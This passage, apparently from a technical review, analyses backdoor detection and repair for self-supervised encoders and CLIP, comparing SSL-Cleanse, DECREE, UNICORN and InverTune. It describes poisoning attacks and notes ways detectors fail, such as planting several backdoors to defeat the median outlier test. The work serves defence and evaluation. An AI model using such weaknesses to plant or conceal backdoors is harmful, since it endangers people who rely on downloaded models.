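A relative test also needs most clusters to be normal. Suppose an attacker plants backdoors for several targets, and five of the ten trigger sizes are 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42 while the others are 100, 100, 102, 105 and 110. The median is 71 and the scaled deviation about 46, so the smallest trigger has an index of only 0.72. The encoder passes, although half its clusters have small triggers. With four small triggers instead of five, the median would stay near 100 and the test would still work. A detector that handles several backdoors well can therefore fail completely after one more.

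The test can't work with only two clusters. The median lies halfway between the two trigger sizes, so both are equally far from it and the index is always 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67, however small one of the triggers is. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022) say in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* that existing trigger-inversion detectors for classifiers can't handle the same two situations, two classes and several attacks at once. They replace the comparison between classes with a statistic called expected transferability and use one fixed threshold for it in every domain.

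Two clusters should rarely be a problem for encoders, because a defender can usually collect varied images and increase $K$. Several targets are harder to rule out, since the attacker decides how many to plant. If the targets are spread over half of the embedding space, increasing $K$ doesn't help, because about half of the triggers will still be small. A fixed cut-off on the smallest trigger would catch that case, so a cautious defender could use both tests.

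## SSL-Cleanse tested on 1,200 encoders

Zheng and colleagues, who developed SSL-Cleanse, tested it on 1,200 encoders, half of them clean and half poisoned with SSL-Backdoor or CTRL. It correctly classified 81.33% of them, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

### The encoders and the verdicts

All the encoders are ResNet-18s, the smallest of the three architectures in the DECREE study. Zheng and colleagues trained them with BYOL, SimCLR or MoCo v2 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet-100. Three algorithms, two datasets and two attacks make 12 settings, each with 50 clean and 50 trojaned encoders.

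An accuracy of 81.33% means 976 correct verdicts. SSL-Cleanse wrongly flagged 74 of the 600 clean encoders, so it correctly passed the other 526. The remaining correct verdicts must be trojaned encoders that it caught:

$$976 - (600 - 74) = 450.$$

SSL-Cleanse detected 75% of the trojaned encoders and wrongly flagged about 12% of the clean ones. Two thirds of its mistakes were missed trojans, which matter more than false alarms to a defender who can download a different encoder.

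DECREE detected 99% of the trojaned encoders in its own study, but most of those encoders had backdoors that worked at least 99% of the time. In Zheng and colleagues' 12 settings, attack success rates ranged from 32% to 82%.

The table breaks the results down by attack and by dataset. The last column shows the average attack success rate across the settings in each row.

| Encoders | Correct verdicts | Accuracy | Average attack success |
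|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 505 of 600 | 84.17% | 58% |
| SSL-Backdoor | 471 of 600 | 78.5% | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 483 of 600 | 80.5% | 58% |
| ImageNet-100 | 493 of 600 | 82.2% | 38% |
| All | 976 of 1,200 | 81.33% | 48% |

### Why CTRL was easier to catch

These accuracies include the clean encoders, which have neither backdoor, so the false alarm rate should be about the same for both attacks. If the trojaned encoders were split evenly between the attacks, SSL-Cleanse detected 242 of 300 CTRL encoders (81%) and 208 of 300 SSL-Backdoor encoders (69%).

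CTRL was the easier attack to detect, which is a little surprising because both DECREE and Neural Cleanse missed it. SSL-Cleanse's separate search for faint changes evidently worked well enough.

The simplest explanation is that CTRL is a more effective attack. In their paper on *DIFT*, a method for removing backdoors during training, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) call CTRL one of the most effective poisoning attacks. In Zheng and colleagues' encoders, it had a higher success rate than SSL-Backdoor in every comparison, although the rates were almost equal with MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100. An encoder that responds strongly to a trigger probably also responds to an incomplete copy of it, so the search can move images into the target cluster with a smaller change.

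Zhu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why stronger backdoors should leave clearer traces. They observe that the embeddings of poisoned images crowd together, and derive an upper limit on the average distance between embeddings that falls as the backdoor gets stronger. But their theorem defines strength as how much closer the trigger brings two images in pixel terms. CTRL makes nearly the same change to every image, so the difference between two images stays about the same and the theorem is almost uninformative about this attack. A patch does bring images closer, because it covers part of what distinguishes them, so if anything the theorem would predict more crowding for SSL-Backdoor.

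The dataset rows in the table also suggest that attack success isn't the whole explanation. Average attack success was 20 points lower on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10, the same gap as between the two attacks, yet SSL-Cleanse was slightly more accurate on ImageNet-100. One possible reason is the number of clusters. The outlier test compares each trigger with 99 others when there are 100 clusters, but with only nine when there are ten, so it can estimate the normal size and spread better on ImageNet-100. This could have made up for the weaker attacks.

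The shape of the trigger may matter too. SSL-Backdoor puts its patch at random positions in the training images, so the encoder probably learns to respond to it anywhere. A search that starts from a random mask could then build up several partial patches in different places, which together cover more of the image than the real one. This problem doesn't arise with a pattern that covers the whole image. Nobody seems to have compared the two attacks at equal success rates across many encoders, which would show how much the shape matters.

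Encoders trained by other researchers can be much more weakly poisoned. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) measured SSL-Backdoor on CIFAR-10 at about 13% with MoCo v2 and 39% with BYOL, both lower than in Zheng and colleagues' encoders. On ImageNet-100, it found that both SSL-Backdoor and CTRL stayed close to chance. SSL-Cleanse would probably catch a smaller share of encoders this weakly poisoned, but missing them would also do less harm.

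### How the number of clusters affects accuracy

In a test on ImageNet-100, smoothing the silhouette scores with a sliding window raised detection accuracy from 50% to 80%. A detector could get 50% by labeling every encoder clean.

The rest of the method was presumably the same in both runs, so using 20 clusters instead of 100 was enough to make the detector useless. The number of clusters affected the results more than the choice of attack or dataset did.

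The test favours the window because ImageNet-100 has a clear number of classes. On a dataset where that number is less clear, a defender could at least repeat the scan with several values of $K$ and see whether the detection result changes.

### How many images the defender needs

Zheng and colleagues also varied the share of the dataset available to the defender. The image counts in the table are approximate for ImageNet-100, which has about 130,000 training images.

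| Share of the data | CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 images | Accuracy on ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 71% | 6,500 | 82% |
| 8% | 4,000 | 79% | 10,400 | 83% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 80% | 13,000 | 85% |

SSL-Cleanse concludes that more data makes detection more accurate. The evidence for this is weak on ImageNet-100, where accuracy rises from 82% to 85%. If each figure comes from 100 encoders, as in the main study, that rise is three more encoders classified correctly, and chance alone would typically move an accuracy of about 80% by four points.

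On CIFAR-10, the drop to 71% is more likely to be real, but a shortage of images is a poor explanation for it. A 5% sample still gives the defender about 250 images per class, compared with 65 on ImageNet-100, where the accuracy held up. The small number of clusters may be the cause again. If a smaller sample causes K-means to merge two of the ten classes, 20% of the classes lose their own cluster, while the same mistake among 100 classes affects only 2%.

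In either case, SSL-Cleanse needs far more images than DECREE, which detected trojaned encoders with only 50. Fifty images can't form 100 clusters, and a defender who needs several thousand would probably have to use an existing dataset.

### Two results for the same setting

Two tables in the paper give different results for CIFAR-10 encoders trained with BYOL and attacked with CTRL. One lists 36 trojaned encoders detected and four false alarms, for an accuracy of 82%. The other lists 38 detected and eight false alarms, for an accuracy of 80%, the same as the CIFAR-10 result above for 10% of the data.

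The discrepancy hardly affects the overall result. Using the second pair of numbers instead of the first would raise the trojaned encoders detected from 450 to 452 and the false alarms from 74 to 78, lowering overall accuracy from 81.33% to 81.17%. Zheng and colleagues again report 1,200 encoders and 82.2% accuracy on ImageNet-100 in the abstract of the 2024 conference version, but those figures don't show which pair is right.

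The discrepancy between the two tables may not be an error. K-means starts from random centres and the trigger search from a random mask, so two scans of the same encoder can give different results. If both tables describe the same 100 encoders, at least six of them got a different verdict the second time, and the number of false alarms doubled. A defender who scans an encoder only once cannot tell whether another scan would change the verdict. Repeating the scan with different random starts would help but take more computing time.

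### Running time

SSL-Cleanse takes about 20 minutes per encoder on two RTX 3090 graphics cards when it uses 10% of ImageNet-100. It runs 200 searches in that time, two for each cluster, or about six seconds per search if the clustering takes little time. DECREE's single search took 16 seconds on a ResNet-18, but with smaller images and different hardware.

SSL-Cleanse runs $2K$ searches for $K$ clusters. At six seconds per search, 1,000 clusters, one for each class in the full ImageNet, would take about 3 hours and 20 minutes.

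That estimate assumes that the length of a search doesn't depend on how many images the defender has. But datasets with more classes usually have more images, and each search stamps its trigger on images from all the other clusters. If the defender keeps the same number of images per cluster and every search goes through all the images, ten times as many clusters would require ten times as many searches, each taking ten times as long, and the scan would take about 33 hours. In their conference slides, Zheng and colleagues criticise Neural Cleanse because its scan time also grows with the square of the number of classes. SSL-Cleanse avoids this growth only if each search uses a fixed number of images.

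Choosing $K$ also adds computation. K-means has to run once for every value in the list, and an exact silhouette score requires the distance between every pair of embeddings. For 13,000 images that is about 84 million distances, which the defender can compute once and reuse for every $K$. Ten times as many images would mean about a hundred times as many pairs, so a defender with a large collection would probably compute the score on a sample.

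### Repairing the encoders

DECREE can detect a backdoor but not remove it, as *GhostEncoder* points out. SSL-Cleanse uses its reconstructed triggers to do both. It keeps a frozen copy of the trojaned encoder as a reference and trains a second encoder to match it. The method makes two altered copies of each clean image. The reference encoder embeds one, and the second encoder learns to give the other a similar embedding. Half of the copies shown to the second encoder also carry the reconstructed trigger, so it learns to ignore the trigger while preserving the useful features.

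After this repair, the average attack success rate was 0.3%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary images. This may suggest that the reconstructed triggers resemble the planted ones, since training an encoder to ignore an unrelated pattern shouldn't remove a backdoor.

However, a defence can remove a backdoor without reconstructing its trigger. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) reports that training a new encoder to imitate a trojaned one on clean images cut the attack success rate from 82.3% to below 1%. The repair step in SSL-Cleanse is also a form of imitation, so part of its success may come from the clean images alone. Repeating the repair with a random pattern in place of the reconstructed trigger would show how much the trigger contributes.

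### Larger encoders and other attacks

ResNet-18 is small by current standards, so the study provides little evidence of how SSL-Cleanse would perform on a large encoder such as CLIP. CLIP's training data covers far more subjects than ImageNet-100, so a defender would need many more clusters to represent them. That would make $K$ harder to estimate and the running time harder to manage.

The 1,200 encoders also don't include any backdoored by an attacker who controls the training, as the attacker in BadEncoder does. SSL-Cleanse should find such a backdoor easily, provided the defender's images form a cluster near the target. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) later ran SSL-Cleanse against both BadEncoder and CTRL, but to repair encoders rather than to detect trojaned ones.

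Zheng and colleagues didn't run DECREE on their encoders either, so their results don't show how much SSL-Cleanse improves on it. Scanning all 1,200 encoders with DECREE at 16 seconds each would take less than six hours, although the ImageNet-100 encoders would need longer if their images are larger. This comparison would also show whether DECREE catches any of the 150 trojaned encoders that SSL-Cleanse missed. If it does, a defender would benefit from using both.

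In 2025, *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* tested both SSL-Cleanse and DECREE on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, it tested DECREE but not SSL-Cleanse, so the two still lacked a side-by-side result in the setting where the cluster estimate matters most.

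## False alarms on clean SimCLR, MoCo v2 and BYOL encoders

Most encoders that people download are presumably clean, so a detector's usefulness depends heavily on how rarely it flags clean ones. SSL-Cleanse flagged 74 of the 600 clean encoders in its study, a false positive rate of 12.3%. DECREE flagged 2 of 111, or 1.8%. DECREE's rate is lower, but it was measured on fewer encoders, which were probably all trained with SimCLR and some of which are closely related.

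### SSL-Cleanse's 74 false alarms

Zheng and colleagues scanned 100 clean ResNet-18 encoders for each combination of three training algorithms and two datasets. The table groups the same 600 encoders by dataset and then by algorithm. The last column gives a 95% Wilson confidence interval, roughly the range of underlying false-alarm rates consistent with the count.

| Clean encoders | Wrongly flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
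|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 28 of 300 | 9.3% | 6.5% to 13.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 46 of 300 | 15.3% | 11.7% to 19.8% |
| SimCLR | 24 of 200 | 12.0% | 8.2% to 17.2% |
| MoCo v2 | 25 of 200 | 12.5% | 8.6% to 17.8% |
| BYOL | 25 of 200 | 12.5% | 8.6% to 17.8% |
| All | 74 of 600 | 12.3% | 9.9% to 15.2% |

The training algorithm made no visible difference to the false-alarm rate, but the intervals are each about nine points wide, so a real difference of a few points could exist. SSL-Cleanse compares an encoder's clusters only with one another, so a property that makes every cluster easier to reach largely cancels out. BYOL might have such a property, because it doesn't push different images apart as SimCLR and MoCo v2 do.

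The dataset seems to matter more. If the true false alarm rates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100 were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. But two of the paper's tables conflict, and one has four more false alarms on CIFAR-10. Using the higher count raises the CIFAR-10 rate to 10.7% and the overall rate to 13.0%, and a gap as large as the remaining one would then occur by chance about 10% of the time.

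SSL-Cleanse also detected more trojaned encoders on ImageNet-100 (239 of 300) than on CIFAR-10 (211 of 300). These counts are its total correct verdicts minus the clean encoders it correctly passed. So part of the difference between the datasets is that SSL-Cleanse flagged ImageNet-100 encoders more often, whether or not they had a backdoor.

### DECREE's two false alarms

Both of DECREE's false alarms were ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10.

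| Clean encoders | Wrongly flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2 of 30 | 6.7% | 1.8% to 21.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 0 of 30 | 0% | 0% to 11.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0% to 20.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0 of 12 | 0% | 0% to 24.3% |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 (two groups) | 0 of 24 | 0% | 0% to 13.8% |
| All | 2 of 111 | 1.8% | 0.5% to 6.3% |

The results table in the paper by Feng and colleagues has a column for each of the three attack targets, and the two false alarms appear in all three. A clean encoder has no target, so each column covers the same 30 encoders. Adding up the columns would give 6 false alarms among 333 clean encoders. The rate would still be 1.8%, but the interval would shrink to between 0.8% and 3.9%, making the evidence look stronger than it is.

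Two false alarms are too few to show that ResNet-18 encoders are especially prone to them. If the two fell at random among the 75 clean CIFAR-10 encoders, both would be on ResNet-18s about 16% of the time. The groups without false alarms are also small. A detector that wrongly flagged 10% of all clean ImageNet encoders would still flag none of 12 about 28% of the time.

### Which algorithms trained DECREE's clean encoders

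Feng and colleagues say they used SimCLR to train the downloaded CLIP encoder further. They don't name an algorithm for the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet encoders, but it was most likely SimCLR too, because their code builds on BadEncoder's, and Jia and colleagues used SimCLR to train the CIFAR-10 encoders for BadEncoder. Feng and colleagues report no clean MoCo v2 or BYOL encoders.

This gap matters because DECREE would use the same cut-off even for an algorithm whose clean encoders normally have lower readings. A defender with a BYOL encoder can't assume the 1.8% rate applies.

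The 24 clean CLIP encoders are probably the same 12 counted twice. Counting them once gives 2 false alarms among 99 encoders, with an interval of 0.6% to 7.1% for the false alarm rate. This count still treats 12 versions of one downloaded model as 12 separate models. If the original CLIP encoder happened to resist small patterns well, all 12 versions probably would too.

The ImageNet encoders may have a common origin too. According to the paper, each has 25,557,032 parameters, exactly as many as a standard ResNet-50 with an output layer for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The CIFAR-10 encoders have no such layer. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the ImageNet encoders started from a published model, perhaps the Google encoder that Jia and colleagues attacked. The best independent evidence therefore comes from the 75 CIFAR-10 encoders, on which the false positive rate was 2.7%.

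### Counts of images and counts of encoders

Saha and colleagues use "FP" differently in the SSL-Backdoor paper, for the number of test images that a downstream classifier wrongly assigns to the attacker's target class. With "goose" as the target, the classifier made 10 such errors on test images containing the trigger when it used a clean BYOL encoder and 2,635 when it used a poisoned one. A high FP count there means that the attack works, not that a detector is unreliable.

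The two meanings are easy to confuse because Saha and colleagues also report "FP" for clean encoders. With one clean BYOL encoder, 126 triggered images were misclassified as vacuum cleaners, but these were ordinary classification mistakes and no detector was involved. In their appendix, Feng and colleagues say that SSL-Backdoor had good false positive scores. They almost certainly mean the image counts, since they scanned no clean encoders in that experiment.

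### How a clean encoder falls below a fixed cut-off

An arbitrary patch has little effect on a clean encoder. In experiments by Saha and colleagues, pasting a patch on every test image changed the average number of wrong "target" predictions for clean BYOL encoders from 19 to 15. But DECREE adjusts every pixel of its pattern by gradient descent to have as much effect on the embedding as possible.

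Such a search can succeed even when the encoder has no backdoor. All encoders respond more strongly to some visual features than to others, and a pattern that exaggerates those features can outweigh the rest of the image. Such a pattern, called an adversarial patch, exploits a weakness that arose in ordinary training. Size alone doesn't distinguish an adversarial patch from a planted trigger, so DECREE wrongly flags any clean encoder that has a small enough adversarial patch.

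On CIFAR-10, the cut-off is about 102 fully replaced pixels. The example clean ResNet-18 encoder needed about 158, but two others in the same group of 30 needed fewer than 102, so the number can differ by more than a third between clean encoders with the same architecture and training data.

The two wrongly flagged encoders were probably close to the cut-off of 0.1. For CIFAR-10, the area under the ROC curve was 0.999, so a clean encoder had a smaller reading than a trojaned one in only about 17 of the 16,875 possible pairs. DECREE caught all 225 trojaned CIFAR-10 encoders, so their readings were all below 0.1. The clean encoders that weren't flagged had larger readings than all of these, so the 17 or so pairs must all involve the two false alarms. On average, each of those two had a larger reading than all but eight or nine of the trojaned encoders.

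A slightly lower cut-off would therefore have avoided both false alarms, but it would also have missed perhaps a dozen of the 225 trojaned encoders. Catching the three CLIP encoders that DECREE missed would have required a higher cut-off. Separate cut-offs for each type of encoder would probably work better than a single compromise, but setting them requires enough clean encoders of each type to see how much their readings vary.

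A longer or better search can find a smaller trigger pattern on any encoder, which makes clean encoders look more suspicious. A search improvement that helps DECREE catch weak backdoors could therefore also increase its false alarms unless the defender adjusts the cut-off.

### Why the outlier test flags clean encoders

SSL-Cleanse has a different problem. It flags an encoder if any cluster's trigger is unusually small compared with the others, and some cluster always has the smallest trigger, even in a clean encoder. In the earlier example with ten clusters, increasing the smallest trigger's size from 40 to 88 still gives an anomaly index of 2.1, just above the cut-off, so SSL-Cleanse would flag the encoder even though one cluster is only slightly easier to reach than the rest.

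This is more likely with more clusters. If trigger sizes are independent and normally distributed, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 21% with 10 clusters and 90% with 100. If the two searches for each cluster were also independent, the chances would be about 37% and 99%.

The actual rates were only 9.3% on CIFAR-10 and 15.3% on ImageNet-100, so the assumptions must be wrong in a way that favours SSL-Cleanse. The most likely reason is that trigger sizes aren't normally distributed. A size can't be less than zero, but some clusters may be very hard to reach and need very large triggers. Most extreme values are then above the median, where SSL-Cleanse ignores them, but they still increase the measured spread.

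Even a moderate imbalance of this kind greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose the logarithms of the sizes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, so about two thirds of triggers are between 74% and 135% of the median size. A trigger then reaches an index of 2 only if it is smaller than about 41% of the median, and only about 0.13% of triggers are that small. With 100 clusters and one search for each, the chance of a false alarm falls from 90% to about 13%, close to the observed rate. With 10 clusters, it falls to about 1%, well below the observed 9.3%. But ten values give a poor estimate of the spread, and when several happen to be close together, a trigger only slightly smaller than the others can look like an outlier.

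Similar clusters may also reduce false alarms by giving the test fewer independent chances to raise one. If several clusters contain breeds of dog, for example, their triggers will probably be similar in size. This explanation requires some clusters to be more alike than others. A property that shifts all the sizes equally would make them correlated but wouldn't reduce false alarms, because the test compares each size with the median.

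The number of clusters isn't the only thing that affects the false alarm rate. If every cluster had the same independent chance of a false alarm on both datasets, the 9.3% rate for CIFAR-10's 10 clusters would imply a rate of about 62% for ImageNet-100's 100 clusters. The actual rate was about a quarter of that, perhaps because more clusters also give a more reliable estimate of what is normal.

A defender could raise the cut-off as the number of clusters grows. Under the normal model with one search per cluster, keeping the false positive rate at 5% would require a cut-off of about 2.6 for 10 clusters and 3.3 for 100. Real trigger sizes don't seem to follow that model, so it would be safer to base the cut-off on index values measured on clean encoders. Raising the cut-off would also make SSL-Cleanse miss more backdoors, and it already misses a quarter of them.

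### What a flag means when trojaned encoders are rare

Half of the encoders in the SSL-Cleanse study were trojaned, as were three quarters of those in the DECREE study. The share among encoders available for download is unknown but probably much smaller, and it strongly affects how much a flag means. Let $\pi$ be the share of encoders that are trojaned, $t$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ its false positive rate. The probability that a flagged encoder is really trojaned is

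$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)f}.$$

Suppose a defender scans 10,000 encoders and 1% of them are trojaned. SSL-Cleanse caught 75% of the trojaned encoders in its study, so at that rate it would flag 75 of the 100 trojaned ones. It would also flag about 1,221 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only about 6% of its flags would be correct. At DECREE's rates, it would flag 99 trojaned encoders and about 178 clean ones, so about 36% of its flags would be correct. The table repeats the calculation for other percentages of trojaned encoders.

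| Share of encoders that are trojaned | SSL-Cleanse: flags that are right | DECREE: flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 5% |
| 1% | 6% | 36% |
| 10% | 40% | 86% |
| 50% | 86% | 98% |

The 36% figure is very uncertain because it depends on two false alarms. Replacing 1.8% with the ends of DECREE's confidence interval gives a range of 14% to 67%. The same calculation for SSL-Cleanse gives 5% to 7%.

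At SSL-Cleanse's rates, a flag raises the probability of a backdoor from 1% to 6%, while a pass lowers it to about 0.3%. A 6% probability may be reason enough to discard the encoder if the defender can easily download another, but it would be poor grounds for publicly accusing the provider of planting a backdoor.

Scanning a flagged encoder again can help if the false alarm came from an unlucky random start. If the two scans' errors were independent, SSL-Cleanse would flag only about 1.5% of clean encoders twice, but it would also flag only 56% of trojaned encoders twice. If 1% of encoders were trojaned, about 27% of those flagged twice would be trojaned. The real improvement is probably smaller, because repeated scans will tend to flag a clean encoder every time if it has one naturally easy cluster.

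Another option is to repair every flagged encoder with SSL-Cleanse. A false alarm would then waste some computing time and perhaps reduce accuracy slightly, although the effect of repairing a clean encoder would need testing.

### Why these rates don't rank the two detectors

The base-rate calculation seems to favour DECREE at every share of trojaned encoders, but the two detection rates were measured on different attacks, and DECREE missed both attacks in the SSL-Cleanse study.

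If all 100 trojaned encoders in the example were of the kind DECREE misses, DECREE would catch none of them and still raise about 178 false alarms. None of its flags would be right, compared with about 6% for SSL-Cleanse. If all 100 were strong BadEncoder backdoors, 36% would be a reasonable estimate of the share of DECREE's flags that are right, while SSL-Cleanse's detection rate would be unknown. The ranking therefore depends on which attacks are common, and neither study measured that.

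The false positive rates of DECREE and SSL-Cleanse are hard to compare because the two methods were tested on different clean encoders. The closest match is ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10, where DECREE wrongly flagged 2 of 30 (6.7%) and SSL-Cleanse 28 of 300 (9.3%). The confidence intervals for these rates overlap almost entirely. Most of DECREE's apparent advantage comes from larger architectures, on which Zheng and colleagues didn't test SSL-Cleanse.

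## UNICORN, InverTune and CLIP-Inspector: other trigger shapes and class names in place of labels

DECREE and SSL-Cleanse can only build triggers by replacing pixels, and neither has class names to use as targets. Among other inversion methods, UNICORN (2023) searches for triggers that aren't simple pixel changes, while InverTune (2025) and CLIP-Inspector (2026) take their targets from text, using CLIP's text encoder.

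### Triggers in a transformed image

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, start from the idea that a trigger may look complicated in pixels but be simple in some other description of the image. A photo filter, for example, changes every pixel by a different amount, but it may be one fixed change to the image's tint. They therefore define a trigger as a mask $m$ and a pattern $t$ that act after a reversible transformation $\phi$:

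$$\tilde{x} = \phi^{-1}\big((1-m)\cdot\phi(x) + m\cdot t\big).$$

The transformation $\phi$ converts the image into the other description, the mask and pattern replace part of that description, and $\phi^{-1}$ converts the result back into pixels. If $\phi$ leaves the image unchanged, this is Neural Cleanse's stamping equation.

The defender doesn't know $\phi$, so UNICORN learns it. One neural network, $P$, stands in for $\phi$ and another, $Q$, for $\phi^{-1}$, and the search adjusts both along with the mask and pattern. Networks this flexible could simply repaint every image as a truck, which would fool a clean model too. UNICORN therefore imposes four constraints:

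- converting an image and converting it back must return nearly the same image, with $\|Q(P(x))-x\| < 0.01$;
- the mask may cover at most 10% of the transformed image;
- the stamped image must look like the original, with a structural similarity (SSIM) above 0.85, where 1 means identical;
- the trigger must work through a small part of the model's internal activity.

To check the last constraint, UNICORN takes about a tenth of the activations in the last convolutional layer from a stamped image and the rest from a different, unstamped image. The model must still predict the target class. Real backdoors seem to meet this constraint. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested the planted trigger on one backdoored classifier this way, and the classifier still predicted the target class 95.32% of the time. In another test, dropping the constraint reduced the average success rate of the inverted triggers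 from 94.25% to 64.56%.

Neural Cleanse and DECREE measure how small a trigger can be while still having a required effect, whereas UNICORN limits the trigger's size and measures its effect. UNICORN flags a classifier if the inverted trigger for any class succeeds on more than 90% of images. The table shows its detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 classifiers, with 20 clean and 20 backdoored models for each trigger.

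| Planted trigger | Neural Cleanse | UNICORN |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Photo filter | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Warping | 67.5% | 92.5% |

Most of the gain on filters comes from the learned transformation, because adding the fourth constraint to Neural Cleanse only raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 55.0%. UNICORN wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean models in every row. Those are probably the same 20 models each time, so the 95% interval for its false positive rate runs from about 1% to 24%. UNICORN also takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

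### UNICORN on a SimCLR encoder

Wang, Mei and colleagues also tried UNICORN on an encoder, which has no class labels. They trained the encoder on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR and backdoored it with BadEncoder, using a white square as the trigger. In place of a label, the search used one reference picture from the attacker's target class and maximised the similarity between its embedding and those of stamped images. To measure success, they trained classifiers for STL-10 on the encoder and counted how many triggered images these classifiers assigned to the target class.

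| Target class | Planted trigger's success | Inverted trigger's success |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 98.92% | 99.92% |
| Truck | 99.81% | 99.75% |
| Horse | 94.88% | 91.35% |
| Average | 97.87% | 97.01% |

The inverted trigger was also a patch in the right corner of the image. So UNICORN can reconstruct a working trigger from an encoder if someone supplies a suitable picture. The experiment doesn't show that UNICORN can detect a trojaned encoder, because it included no clean encoders and the search already had the right target class. A flexible search might well find a pattern that moves image embeddings towards a truck's on a clean encoder too.

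DECREE already finds white squares without a reference picture, so the experiment doesn't test the learned transformation on a trigger for which an encoder scan would need it. CTRL's faint repeating pattern would be a better test. The closest trigger to CTRL's in the classifier experiments is probably SIG, which adds faint stripes to the whole image. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, UNICORN's inverted trigger for SIG succeeded 99.17% of the time, compared with 89.69% for Neural Cleanse's.

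A defender scanning an encoder without knowing the target would have to try many reference pictures, perhaps one from each of SSL-Cleanse's clusters. Neural Cleanse took about 28 seconds per class in the DECREE study. At 2.7 times that, 100 reference pictures would take a little over two hours, and the defender would still need to measure how often a scan finds an effective trigger in a clean encoder.

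### Finding the target among 1,000 class names

CLIP's text encoder makes targets much easier to supply, because it turns any caption into an embedding that images can be moved towards. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) creates its list of captions by inserting the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes into standard templates.

Searching for a trigger for each of 1,000 names would be slow, so InverTune first narrows the list to one. It computes a universal adversarial perturbation, a single small change that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible. The perturbation has no particular wrong class as its goal. But if a backdoor has made one class unusually easy to reach, the easiest way to cause errors should be to push images into that class. InverTune therefore counts how often the model predicts each class with and without the perturbation, and picks the class with the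 largest rise:

$$y_t = \arg\max_y \big(P_{\text{adv}}(y) - P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big).$$

Sun and colleagues tested this on CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder and six different backdoors, all with "mushroom" as the target. InverTune identified "mushroom" as the target every time. The last two columns of the table show how often the planted trigger worked and how often InverTune's reconstruction did.

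| Attack and trigger | Rise in "mushroom" (points) | Next largest rise (points) | Planted trigger's success | Inverted trigger's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP, patch | 97.2 | agaric, 2.1 | 98.4% | 89.7% |
| Blended, faint noise | 61.1 | doormat, 4.8 | 96.4% | 90.2% |
| BadNet, noise patch | 39.9 | echidna, 23.3 | 87.7% | 83.7% |
| SIG, stripes | 37.4 | agaric, 17.6 | 82.6% | 76.4% |
| WaNet, warping | 26.4 | agaric, 26.0 | 96.2% | 90.8% |
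| BadEncoder, white patch | 4.2 | pillow, 0.6 | 80.1% | 75.6% |

An agaric is a kind of mushroom, so the near tie for WaNet is less worrying than it looks. The 2026 conference version of *InverTune* tests repairs that use the wrong name. Repairing the BadCLIP model with "agaric" as the assumed target still cut the attack success rate from 98.36% to 0.97%. With "maillot" the rate fell only to 49.38%, and with "bee", an unrelated class, only to 78.88%. Sun and colleagues argue that 1,000 varied names will nearly always include something close to the real target. That seems reasonable for objects and animals, but less so for a target such as a digit or a particular person.

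BadEncoder gives by far the weakest signal. It is also the attack in the table most like those in the DECREE study, because it alters only the image encoder. The signal may be weak partly because BadEncoder pulls triggered images towards a picture of a mushroom, whereas InverTune measures their similarity to the word. The backdoored model also predicted "mushroom" for 422 of the 50,000 images without the perturbation. If the images are spread evenly over the classes, only about 50 of them show mushrooms, so part of the bias existed before the perturbation and doesn't count towards the rise.

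InverTune picks the class with the largest rise, so it picks one even in a clean model. Sun and colleagues expect a clean model's errors to be spread roughly evenly. If so, a concentrated rise would be evidence of a backdoor. But the cut-off would have to be below 4.2 points to catch BadEncoder, and a defender would need to measure many clean models to know whether a rise that small is unusual. InverTune is mainly a repair method, and the success rates in the table measure reconstruction on models with known backdoors.

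### InverTune's loss

With a target chosen, InverTune searches for a mask and pattern using Neural Cleanse's stamping equation. Let $E_I$ and $E_T$ be CLIP's image and text encoders, $x$ an ordinary image, $\tilde{x}$ the stamped one, and $y_1,\dots,y_N$ the captions. The main part of the loss moves stamped images towards the target caption $y_t$ and away from the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(E_I(\tilde{x}),E_T(y_t))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(E_I(\tilde{x}),E_T(y_j))/\tau\big)}, \qquad \tau = 0.07.$$

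It has the same form as SimCLR's loss, with captions in place of altered copies. Three other terms hold the trigger back. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}}$ is the distance between the embeddings of the stamped and original images, after scaling both to length 1. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$ is 1 minus their structural similarity, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$ is the size of the mask. The total is

$$\mathcal{L} = 5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}.$$

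The embedding term is almost the opposite of DECREE's objective, because it penalises a pattern for moving an embedding further than necessary. Removing this term reduced the inverted trigger's success on the BadCLIP model from 89.7% to 46.9%. The search is also sensitive to the weight of the size penalty, and raising that weight from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the success rate to 20.8%.

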